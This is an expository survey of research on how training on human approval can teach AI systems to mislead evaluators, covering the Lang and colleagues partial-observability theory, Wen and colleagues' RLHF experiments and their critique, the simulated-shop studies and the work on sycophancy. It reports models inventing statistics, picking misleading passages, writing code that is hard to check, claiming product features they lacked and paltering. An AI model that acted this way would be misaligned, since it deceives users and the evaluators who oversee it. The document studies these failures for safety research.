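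If the installation has an even chance of working, the best policy is to try it with default logging, which is worth 2 points on average. Training never selects this policy, because a quiet log can mean either a silent success or no attempt, and the assistant can get a quiet log every time by not trying. Trying with default logging produces a quiet log half the time and a visible error otherwise, so this policy always looks worse than doing nothing.

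If the evaluator thinks a quiet log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, training selects an assistant that skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. Below 30%, training selects one that installs NumPy with verbose logging. The simulations matched this prediction too, except in four settings where the formula predicted that the assistant would skip the installation but it chose verbose logging.

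Verbose logging is a mild failure. Filan told Emmons he would quite like an AI that took pains to keep him informed, and Emmons agreed that overjustification is not necessarily a problem in itself, calling it a tax on caution. But the burden falls on the user, while the AI gets the better rating. The paper's model may also understate the harm of long logs, because it assumes that the evaluator takes in everything on the screen. In practice, 4,000 lines of routine output could hide an error message, so a developer who rewards thoroughness might get concealment instead.

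Raters could choose how suspicious to be based on how it will affect training. Emmons said that the team had considered this and called it "strategically choosing B". It can help, as in the even-odds CUDA case, but Lang and colleagues also give an example where no way of rating makes the AI aim for the best outcome. In it, an AI can aim for outcome A, B or C, of which C is the best. B and C look the same to raters, and attempts at C occasionally end in A. If raters prefer the look of B and C, training settles on B, because aiming for B always produces that look. If they prefer the look of A, training settles on A.

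### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

These failures arise partly because ordinary RLHF assumes that people saw everything. A learner that accounted for what they believed might do better. Emmons gave Filan an extreme example, in which a faulty screen swaps red and blue. Someone who prefers red chooses blue because it looks red on the screen, so ordinary RLHF learns that they prefer blue. A learner that accounts for the fault correctly infers that they prefer red.

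The NumPy example works similarly. Suppose the evaluator gives a quiet log a 10% chance of meaning a silent success, so the log has an apparent value of 0.5 points. The learner can work out from ratings of unambiguous logs that stopping after Python is worth 0. If it also knows the 10% figure, it can infer that 10% of the value of a silent success is 0.5, so a silent success is worth 5, which is correct. It can then train the assistant to install NumPy quietly, even though no evaluator ever rated a quiet log highly.

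The CUDA example works out less well, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had set errors to be discarded. If an evaluator who sees a success thinks the two cases equally likely, the ratings determine only the average of their values, which is 10. Both are worth 10 in the example, but the ratings would be the same if a success with errors discarded were worth 20 and a success with errors logged were worth 0. A learner that settled on those values would train the assistant to discard errors, even though it had a perfect account of what the evaluator believed.

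Theorem 5.2 states exactly how much remains unknown. Write the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix B, which turns the returns of sequences into apparent returns of observations, and write Γ for the matrix that adds up the rewards of states into returns. A candidate return function G̃ fits every choice the evaluator could make if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

where c is a constant. The kernel, ker B, contains the changes in return that average out to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the observation. The image, im Γ, contains the returns that one can build by giving each state a reward. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, as in the NumPy example, the choices determine the true return up to a constant. If it contains anything else, more ratings of the same kind will not help.

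Emmons explained the condition to Filan in terms of proportions. Each rating reflects a mixture of the outcomes the evaluator thinks possible. If two outcomes appear in different proportions in different ratings, a learner can separate their values, as a shopper can work out the prices of apples and pears from two bills that list them in different proportions. The learner can recover only the total if the proportions never change.

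Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two versions of each example, all with r = 1. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four cases, and the corrected learner found the best policy in three.

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a quiet log | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Discards errors | Discards errors |
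| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% silent success | Skips NumPy | Default logging (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% silent success | Verbose logging | Default logging (best) |

Success in three out of four examples overstates the case for the method. The ambiguity remains in both CUDA examples, and the paper attributes the success in one of them to luck. The conditions were also about as favourable as possible, because the learner had the evaluator's exact beliefs and exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences, without the noise of a limited number of real ratings. The results show that the correction can work, at least on problems with a handful of states.

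Correction can even make things worse. Suppose A and B look alike and are each worth 1, while C looks different and is worth 2. Ordinary RLHF correctly chooses C. A corrected learner that assumes people see A and B as equally likely can infer only that their values average 1. It could therefore conclude that A is worth 5 and B is worth −3, which also fits the ratings, and choose A. A developer who uses the method needs a rule, preferably a cautious one, for choosing among the values that fit. Lang and colleagues leave that for future work.

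### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

A developer would never know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so it matters how much a small mistake about them affects the inferred return. Theorem 5.4 is somewhat reassuring. If there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed belief matrix is at most some small ρ, then the error in the inferred return is at most ρ times the size of the true return times a factor that depends on B. Halving ρ therefore halves the bound. The same bound applies to the error in the estimated value of any policy.

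However, the factor can be large when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish between outcomes, because the learner then has to magnify small differences in the ratings to recover the values.

In the NumPy example, a small error in the developer's estimate of the evaluator's belief can change the assistant's behavior. The evaluator gives a quiet log a 10% chance of meaning success, and the learner divides 0.5 by that figure to get 5. If the developer assumes 11%, the result is about 4.5, and the assistant still behaves correctly. If the developer assumes 20%, the result is 2.5. A verbose success, which evaluators can see and rate directly, is worth 4, so the assistant returns to the original failure of verbose logging. This happens whenever the assumed figure is above 12.5%, only 2.5 percentage points over the true one, and few developers could measure a rater's beliefs that precisely.

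### Simpler models of belief

Spelling out beliefs over whole sequences is also impractical for realistic tasks. A task with 20 steps and ten possible states at each step has up to 10²⁰ sequences, and nobody reading a log assigns a probability to each. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether the robot hand grasped the ball or whether the proof is correct. A belief is then a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. The evaluator has a value for each feature, and the rating is the sum of these values, each weighted by the believed strength of its feature.

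This version also covers evaluators who see everything but cannot judge it. A person may see a complete proof and still be wrong about whether it has the feature "correct". In the earlier model, that person would count as fully informed.

A developer who knows what the evaluator could not see can attribute the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. In the 2017 example of the simulated robot hand, people gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A developer who knows about this mistake can treat the good ratings as evidence that people value grasping, and reward real grasps in training.

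Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity. This holds if the evaluator's beliefs across the observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur. Suppose raters care about whether a program is fast and whether it is safe. If they always believe that fast programs are safe and slow ones unsafe, a developer can learn from their ratings only what the two features are worth together. Adding programs that they believe are fast but unsafe would reveal what each feature is worth. The developer therefore has a practical reason to include such cases in the comparisons, even without doing the mathematics.

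The paper also relaxes the requirement that the developer know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A developer can use a substitute that covers the true belief model, which means that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. If the substitute is also complete, it leads to the right returns. Roughly, a substitute covers the true model if a linear map takes its features to the evaluator's features and agrees with what the evaluator believes about each observation. The paper proposes building such substitutes from large pretrained models, whose internal representations may already contain many of the concepts that people use. It is purely theoretical and does not test this proposal. Whether a model's internal concepts correspond to a rater's mistaken impressions is an open empirical question.

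*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to estimate beliefs from data, though the beliefs are its own rather than the evaluator's. The learner cannot see the true state, which may include the user's goals and interpretations, so it infers the state from text and clicks using an imperfect model of how the state changes. Errors in that model distort the inferred states, which distorts the comparisons and then the estimated rewards.

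Their bound on the final error has one part that shrinks as people supply more comparisons, another that comes from the imperfect model and that more ratings cannot reduce, and a smaller term for a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. The bound holds only if errors fade with time, which requires the situation to depend less and less on its distant past. They capture this with a number α that must be below 1. The average error in the inferred state can reach up to 1/(1 − α) times the error added at each step, which is twice that error when α is 0.5 and ten times when α is 0.9. A long conversation in which an early misunderstanding affects everything afterwards might not meet the condition.

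This suggests that a developer who replaces known beliefs with learned ones should expect an error that no amount of feedback will remove. It doesn't estimate what a rater believed when they read a clean log.

### Unknown beliefs and reports written by the AI

Correction is difficult mainly because developers rarely know what evaluators believe and cannot work it out from ratings alone. In the CUDA example, suppose one evaluator has 50% suspicion and dislikes concealment mildly (r = 1), while another has 30% suspicion and dislikes it strongly (r = 5). The quiet log has an apparent return of −2 for both, and their ratings of every other log would match too. But a hidden failure is worth −5 to the first and −9 to the second. Lang and colleagues note that nobody can learn from people's choices both how they choose and what they value without further assumptions.

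Asking raters what they think happened would supply some of the missing information, but their answers would vary from person to person and go out of date. How much a rater trusts a quiet log depends on how they expect the AI to behave, and training changes how it behaves. Filan describes the difficulty as finding an equilibrium, because the AI will learn to overjustify if he thinks deception is likely and to deceive if he thinks it is very unlikely. In the model, a perfect reasoner who knew the AI's exact policy would make no error on average, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic. All their evaluators are simulated, so finding out how large the errors are in practice requires experiments with people.

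The assumption that observations depend only on the state of the world also excludes cases where the AI tells people what it has done, which is the most common way they find out. The assistant can affect the log by choosing a command, but the log also depends on what the computer does. When the assistant writes "CUDA is installed and working", it chooses the observation directly, and it can write this whether or not it is true.

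If a developer treated the report as one more part of the state, the correction would require knowing what the evaluator would believe after every possible report, including reports nobody has written yet. The assistant could also search for the wording that gets the highest ratings. If it sent the same report after every outcome, the developer would learn almost nothing from the ratings about which outcome people prefer.

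The warning in Theorem 4.5 probably does carry over, because its proof needs only a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, whether the evaluator's false belief came from a log or from a sentence. Emmons told Filan that he expects the same trade-off in any process that maximises how good people believe the world to be, although he had not checked the mathematics. A developer can therefore use the model to look for problems even where it can't solve them. For each task, the developer can list the outcomes that the evaluator couldn't tell apart, including any that the AI could make indistinguishable by what it writes, and check whether the worst of them is also the easiest to produce.

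## Test whether approval follows the truth

To find out what happened in a real training run, a developer has to measure approval and correctness on the same work, before and after training.

### The before-and-after test

The developer first chooses tasks with gold labels, which are trusted verdicts on whether an output is correct. These labels must come from a source other than the approval being tested. For a program, the label might come from many tests the model has never seen. For a question about a document, it might come from several people who read the whole document without a time limit.

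The developer also keeps a copy of the model from just before training on approval begins. This copy and the trained model do the same tasks, and evaluators judge the results with the same time, tools, instructions and pay as the people whose ratings go into training. An expert with several hours might catch nearly every error, but that would reveal little about what a rater with three minutes rewards. The evaluators shouldn't know which model produced an output, and none of them should judge the same task twice, because the first attempt makes the second easier.

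For each model, the developer then calculates three figures: correctness (the share of outputs that are right according to the gold labels), approval (the share that evaluators accept) and the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right). If c is correctness, T is the share of correct outputs that evaluators accept, and F is the false positive rate, then

approval = c × T + (1 − c) × F

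Approval can therefore rise because c, T or F rises. In this invented example, it goes from 60% to 70% in three different ways.

| | Correct outputs (c) | Correct outputs accepted (T) | Wrong outputs accepted (F) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| After, if the work improves | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| After, if correct work becomes easier to recognise | 50% | 100% | 40% | 70% |
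| After, if wrong work becomes more convincing | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

A developer would be glad of either of the first two changes and alarmed by the third. Approval by itself can't distinguish them.

The same problem arises when software tests replace human raters. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) compares sets of training tasks whose tests differ in quality. The set that produced the highest reward during training did not improve average performance on separate tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrongly accepted fixes lowered the reward but did not detectably change performance on those separate tasks. The reward can't show which tests are better because it is calculated from the tests being compared.

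The false positive rate can also mislead if training changes which tasks the model gets wrong. Suppose a model makes 20 obvious mistakes, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 60% chance. Its false positive rate is 35%. If training only fixes the obvious mistakes, the rate rises to 60%, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. Comparing the model before and after training only on tasks it got wrong both times avoids this problem.

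Human labels are not always reliable enough to serve as gold labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report how much their annotators agreed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets were systematic, so they would not simply average out. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A majority vote on such a question is a poor gold label, and the test works best on tasks with factually right or wrong answers. Even on those tasks, it helps to have evaluators judge two batches of work from the same model, to see how much the figures vary by chance.

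### A test with real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the main early test of this kind. It used about 150 hours of human evaluation on two tasks, reading and programming.

In the reading task, Llama-2-7B, a small language model, answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The answers counted as correct came from three to five people who had read without a time limit. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to read the question, the passage and the argument and decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

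In the programming task, the model Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its puzzle, an average of 34 tests. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale, and only confidence above 50% counted as approval. Wen and colleagues had dropped recruits who did badly in a trial round, for instance by agreeing with every argument, so less carefully chosen evaluators might well do worse.

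They trained the reading model in two separate runs. In one, the reward model imitated people who had judged arguments about similar passages with no time limit. In the other, it learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they used a substitute. Because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 between the evaluators and the gold labels. It was therefore a reasonable imitation of a hurried programmer. But the model was not trained on human ratings, and people only judged the results.

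Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, while the other figures all went up.

| Training run | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

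In the first run, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. The false positive rate rose by about 24 points in both reading runs and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from tasks that both models got wrong, so the increase can't be due to training fixing the obvious mistakes.

Chance is an unlikely explanation as well. With about 100 such tasks per run, the standard error of each increase is roughly 7 points. The evidence is weaker for programming, because only ten people made all the judgements. Nine of the ten made more errors with the trained model, and the test across evaluators was only just significant (p = 0.049). Laziness doesn't explain the results either. The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly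 more tests.

To check whether any further training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot, Wen and colleagues trained models on the gold labels and had people evaluate 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than before, so most of the earlier rise came from the choice of reward.

### How the trained models won approval

Evaluators explained their verdicts in writing, so Wen and colleagues could work out what had persuaded them. Both reading models invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. For a question about open-access journals, it made up passages with figures for the gain to the British and American economies, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics.

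The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. One question asks whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, are robots or aliens. The correct answer is robots. Before training, the model chose aliens and quoted a passage that an evaluator found irrelevant. After training, it still chose aliens but quoted lines that made the Belphins sound like visitors from the stars, and the evaluator accepted those lines as the evidence needed. This is a clear case of curated approval, since the evaluator could have found the lines suggesting that the Belphins are robots but had only three minutes for the whole passage.

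Other arguments became more consistent. The earlier model sometimes argued for one answer and then concluded in favour of the other, which exposed the error. After training, the model stuck to its choice.

Errors in the programs became harder to catch with a quick check. The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on tests. An evaluator wrote three to five tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. The programs were also less likely to contain the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, while the earlier model's program failed the first one. The evaluator reasonably preferred the trained model's program, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's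 program.

Looking for signs of deception inside the model is not a safe way to avoid the expense of human evaluation. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the model from this experiment. Spot checks by the developer are not a safe substitute either, because the developer may be misled by the same arguments as everyone else.

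### The dispute over the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. They examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, which they estimated made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

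Under those conditions, the model could not learn to be correct and could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena run with the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as they had in the original run. They also noticed that the model had learned to answer about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle it (Llama 3.1), and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So cutting the passages can't fully explain the original result, which seems to depend on set-up details that few developers would choose.

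Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators have limited information too. That is a fair defence of limiting what the evaluator sees, and Lang and colleagues analyse that situation. It is a weaker defence of cutting the passage for the model that has to answer the question. The published paper mentions neither choice.

The criticism changes the explanation of the reading results more than the results themselves. The human evaluators did have the passages, and they accepted more wrong answers after training. But Wen and colleagues attributed this to standard training, and that claim is now doubtful for the reading task. When the model could produce a correct answer and the judge could recognise it, training improved the answers.

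Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators in their rerun, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. The false positive rate can rise even when accuracy does. They also didn't rerun the other reading experiment or the programming one. In the programming experiment, they found that around a third of the puzzle descriptions were cut off and that the model could write only short programs. This may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read, although they don't say it accounts for the programming results. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how far this experiment shows models acting on it.

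### A marketplace where the truth is known

If a model misleads people only when it can't find out the truth, developers could fix most of the problem by giving it better information. An experiment with a simulated shop can test whether the model misleads only in those cases, because the assistant only sometimes has the fact the customer wants.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shop. A customer sees three products, such as televisions, and usually their prices. Each product has eight features that only the assistant can see, some of them marked "not specified". The customer needs one particular feature, asks the assistant about it, and then buys a product or leaves.

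The experiment uses a utility score to measure what the customer gains. Leaving without a purchase scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a product that has the feature scores the price of the cheapest available product with that feature, divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required screen and cost $300 and $400, buying the first scores 1 and the second 0.75.

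A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, also simulated the customers and raters in training. It played the shopper and picked the better service in each pair of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. As training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell, until the average customer would have been better off leaving the shop.

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same team then examined what the assistant told people. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, changing only what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, which had the required feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about that feature. Customers would be most pleased to hear that the cheapest product had everything they needed. Another language model then sorted the assistant's statements into three kinds. The table gives the percentages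 for Llama-3-8b.

| What the assistant knew | Before: claims it has the feature | Before: leaves it open | Before: claims it lacks it | After: claims it has the feature | After: leaves it open | After: claims it lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 | 84.5 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

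A table like this is called a confusion matrix. In each half, every row adds up to 100, and an honest assistant would have high numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The diagonal values are 87.5, 62.3 and 61.9 before training, and 97.8, 9.7 and 25.8 after.

The top row improved, so a developer who tested the assistant only on products that had the feature would conclude that training had made it more accurate. But the other two rows show that the top row improved because the assistant now tells most users that the product has what they want. False positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had been told that the feature was missing. The older Llama-2-7b had similar rates after training, at 79.1% and 70.9%.

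The table's columns show how much the customer, who sees only the claim, can learn from it. The three versions are equally common, so before the customer hears anything, the chance that the product is listed with the feature is one in three. Before training, a claim that it had the feature raised that chance to 73% (87.5 out of a column total of 120.2). After training, the same claim raises it only to 39% (97.8 out of 250.2). A claim that the product lacks the feature is still informative, and matches the assistant's information about 79% of the time, but the assistant has almost stopped making it.

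The bottom row matters most for the dispute about the reading task. In that row, the assistant had the relevant fact and could have passed it on, yet training still made it mislead most customers. Giving the assistant better information doesn't remove the incentive to mislead if the rater still can't check the answer. Missing information did make the problem somewhat worse, since false claims increased more when the feature was unspecified.

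#### What the assistant still "knew"

Liang and colleagues also tested whether training had confused the assistant or only changed what it told people. They asked the model directly, in a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief. Training changed these probabilities less than it changed the assistant's claims. After training, the assistant claimed much more often that products had the feature, including when it gave "yes" a low probability.

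They summarise this with a measure they call the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's internal belief and whether it claims that the statement is true. The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 if they are unrelated. A model that consistently lied would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285.

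The estimates need some caution. The direct question offered only "yes" and "no", so a model with no information could not answer "don't know". Liang and colleagues also warn that the probability of one word may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The finding is still useful because an auditor may get a more accurate answer from the same model by asking outside the sales conversation. This might not work for Wen and colleagues' programs. The shop assistant had the fact in its instructions, whereas a model that writes a faulty program may have nothing inside it that marks the program as faulty.

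Some of the misleading answers contained no false statement. When a customer asked for a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, the trained assistant said the cheapest vacuum "may meet" the requirement, recommended it, and praised its price and cord. The assistant had information that two others definitely had the filter. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. An AI judge found it much more often after training, when it was also associated with a larger loss to the customer (0.89 points of utility, compared with 0.49 before). These counts are less reliable than the confusion matrix because people asked to identify paltering in 30 sample cases hardly agreed with each other, and the AI judge matched their majority verdict in 70% of them.

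#### What simulated raters cannot show

A simulated shop has perfect gold labels because the researchers decide which products have which features. They can also change one fact and hold everything else constant, which would be hard in a real shop. But the rewards came from a language model's prediction of what a shopper would like. The model had no money at stake, and it may have accepted claims more readily than a person who has bought a bad television before. Real customers might also look up the product elsewhere or stop using the assistant. The rates of 84.5% and 67.9% therefore show how far training can go when the rater accepts what it is told, but they don't predict the rate for an assistant trained on feedback from real customers.

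In a separate study, Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop in ten of the simulated scenarios, choosing from fixed questions to which the assistant had prepared answers. Those who used the model trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 on average, although their average utility was −0.16. Their ratings had no significant correlation with their utility. The others used a model trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome. They gave it 3.69 on average, and their average utility was 0.43, so comparing the two models by approval alone would have missed the difference in utility.

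Real people can therefore be pleased with the answers that a simulated rater teaches a model to give. The study didn't include the model from before training, so it can't show how much the participants' false positive rate rose. It also didn't use their ratings to train a model, so real shoppers might have rewarded different behaviour.

### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt one reading of the results so far, that a model is fairly truthful until training on approval makes it less so. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Many researchers attribute sycophancy to human preferences, but few had checked whether it was present before models were trained on them.

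They could check this because the developers of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, published copies from each stage of training. They ran three tests on every copy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often it agrees with the user's stated opinion, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as reassuring users or accepting a doubtful premise. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

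| Test | Model | After initial training on text | After worked examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
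| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. The largest increase on the Perez test for OLMo 3, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewards verifiable results and doesn't use preferences.

Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity that separates sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. On average, the worked examples triggered it about as strongly as the preference data, and the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many worked examples. For every model, the four datasets that triggered the pattern most strongly were all collections of worked examples.

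This is good evidence against the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in finished models, at least for models of this size. The SycEval results also count against the claim that preference training always makes models less truthful, because two of the three models became better at standing by correct answers.

It is much weaker evidence against the findings about approval and truth. None of the three tests measures whether people accept wrong work as right. A model can refuse to flatter anyone and still write a faulty program that passes an evaluator's tests. Sycophancy from earlier stages also can't explain the increases in the shop or in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which compared each model with itself just before that training. The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of preference training depends on what the raters can see and what they reward.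 The shop trained a model on a single task with a rater who couldn't check the answers, while the open models learned from much broader data.

Two of Yang and colleagues' own findings also leave room for preferences to play a role. In all three model families, the answers that won comparisons triggered the sycophantic pattern more than the answers that lost, so the comparisons did push toward sycophancy. Many of the worked examples were also written by larger models that had themselves gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy in those examples may therefore have come from somebody's approval of an earlier model, though the published data can't confirm or rule this out.

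The main lesson for developers is to run the before-and-after test at every stage and to look at how often evaluators accept wrong answers, as well as how much that rate changes. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers on the reading task before any reinforcement learning. A developer who looked only at the increase would fail to address those initial errors.

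## Account for who selected the evidence

When the trained shop assistant replied that the cheapest vacuum "may meet" the need for a HEPA filter, a suspicious customer could have taken the vague answer as a sign that the vacuum lacked one. A shop that knew its vacuum had the filter would want customers to know.

In 1981, two economists showed that, under certain conditions, hiding bad news is pointless if the audience assumes the worst about silence. But these conditions are hard to meet, and even an audience that reasons perfectly can approve twice as much work as it should.

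### Why hiding bad news can be pointless

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who know more than buyers do about a product and can withhold evidence but not fake it. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect any information the seller withholds to be unfavourable.

Suppose an assistant writes programs and a separate system runs ten tests on each. Every number of passed tests from 0 to 10 is equally common. The assistant can attach the test record to its work or leave it out, but it can't alter the record. Raters know the record exists, and they rate each program by the number of tests they expect it to pass.

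At first, the raters don't treat a missing record as a bad sign and assume an average score of 5. A program that passes six or more tests then gets a better rating with its record attached, so training teaches the assistant to attach it. Now only programs that score from 0 to 5 lack a record, and their average is 2.5. Once raters notice this and assume 2.5 when a record is missing, programs that pass three, four or five tests also get a better rating with the record attached.

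The programs still without a record now pass one test on average, so a program that passes two should attach its record. That lowers the average to 0.5, so a program that passes one should attach its record too. Only programs that pass no tests are left, so a missing record now shows that a program passes none. Economists call this unravelling.

If raters assume that whatever the assistant leaves out is as bad as it could be, the assistant gets its best ratings by showing everything, even if no one requires it to. The same reasoning helps an evaluator who sees three passing tests that the model picked out of ten. If the evaluator assumes that the other seven fail, a model with six passing tests has an incentive to show all six.

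### What unravelling needs

The argument fails if the assistant can make up the evidence. An assistant's claim that all ten tests pass does not prove that they do. The reading model trained by Wen and colleagues invented statistics that persuaded an evaluator. Raters need something they can check, such as a record that the assistant cannot edit.

Raters also have to know that the assistant has something to disclose. Suppose the testing system is down half the time, and raters can't tell a record that never existed from one that the assistant left out. Some missing records now belong to good programs, so raters shouldn't assume the worst. Following the same steps as before, they would treat a missing record as worth about 4.1 passes. A program that passes no tests would then get credit for about four, and any program that passes four or fewer would do better without its record.

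Making raters more sceptical doesn't solve this, because they then also penalise an assistant that is silent for honest reasons. In the CUDA example, raters suspicious enough to prevent hiding taught the assistant to make attempts that would probably fail.

A rater must also be able to tell which facts count as bad news. This is obvious for a failed test but much less so for personal advice. If an assistant recommends a job and doesn't mention that the office is small and quiet, a rater can't assume the worst without knowing whether the user likes such offices.

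Finally, disclosure has to take little effort from both the assistant and the rater. A rater with three minutes can't read everything that might matter or penalize the assistant for every missing fact.

### People are not sceptical enough

Even when all these conditions hold, the audience has to draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do. In a simple laboratory game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what they had learned.

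Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Withholding it would have been useless against a fully sceptical audience, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

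A model in training has an advantage over those senders, because it is trained on thousands of ratings that reflect how raters respond to omissions. Raters are usually like the receivers without feedback, since nobody tells them afterwards what an answer left out. A developer could run practice rounds in which raters judge an answer and then see what information the assistant had. The experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, although it used a simple game rather than long documents about unfamiliar work.

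Raters who are only a little sceptical will still overestimate programs that hide their records. If raters in the ten-test example take only the first step and value a missing record at 2.5, programs that pass two tests or fewer will still hide their records. These programs pass one test on average, so raters overestimate them by 1.5 tests.

### A perfect reasoner who approves too much

Unravelling reveals facts the assistant already has, but it doesn't stop the assistant from choosing which facts to find out. The assistant can win a lot of approval through that choice without lying or omitting anything.

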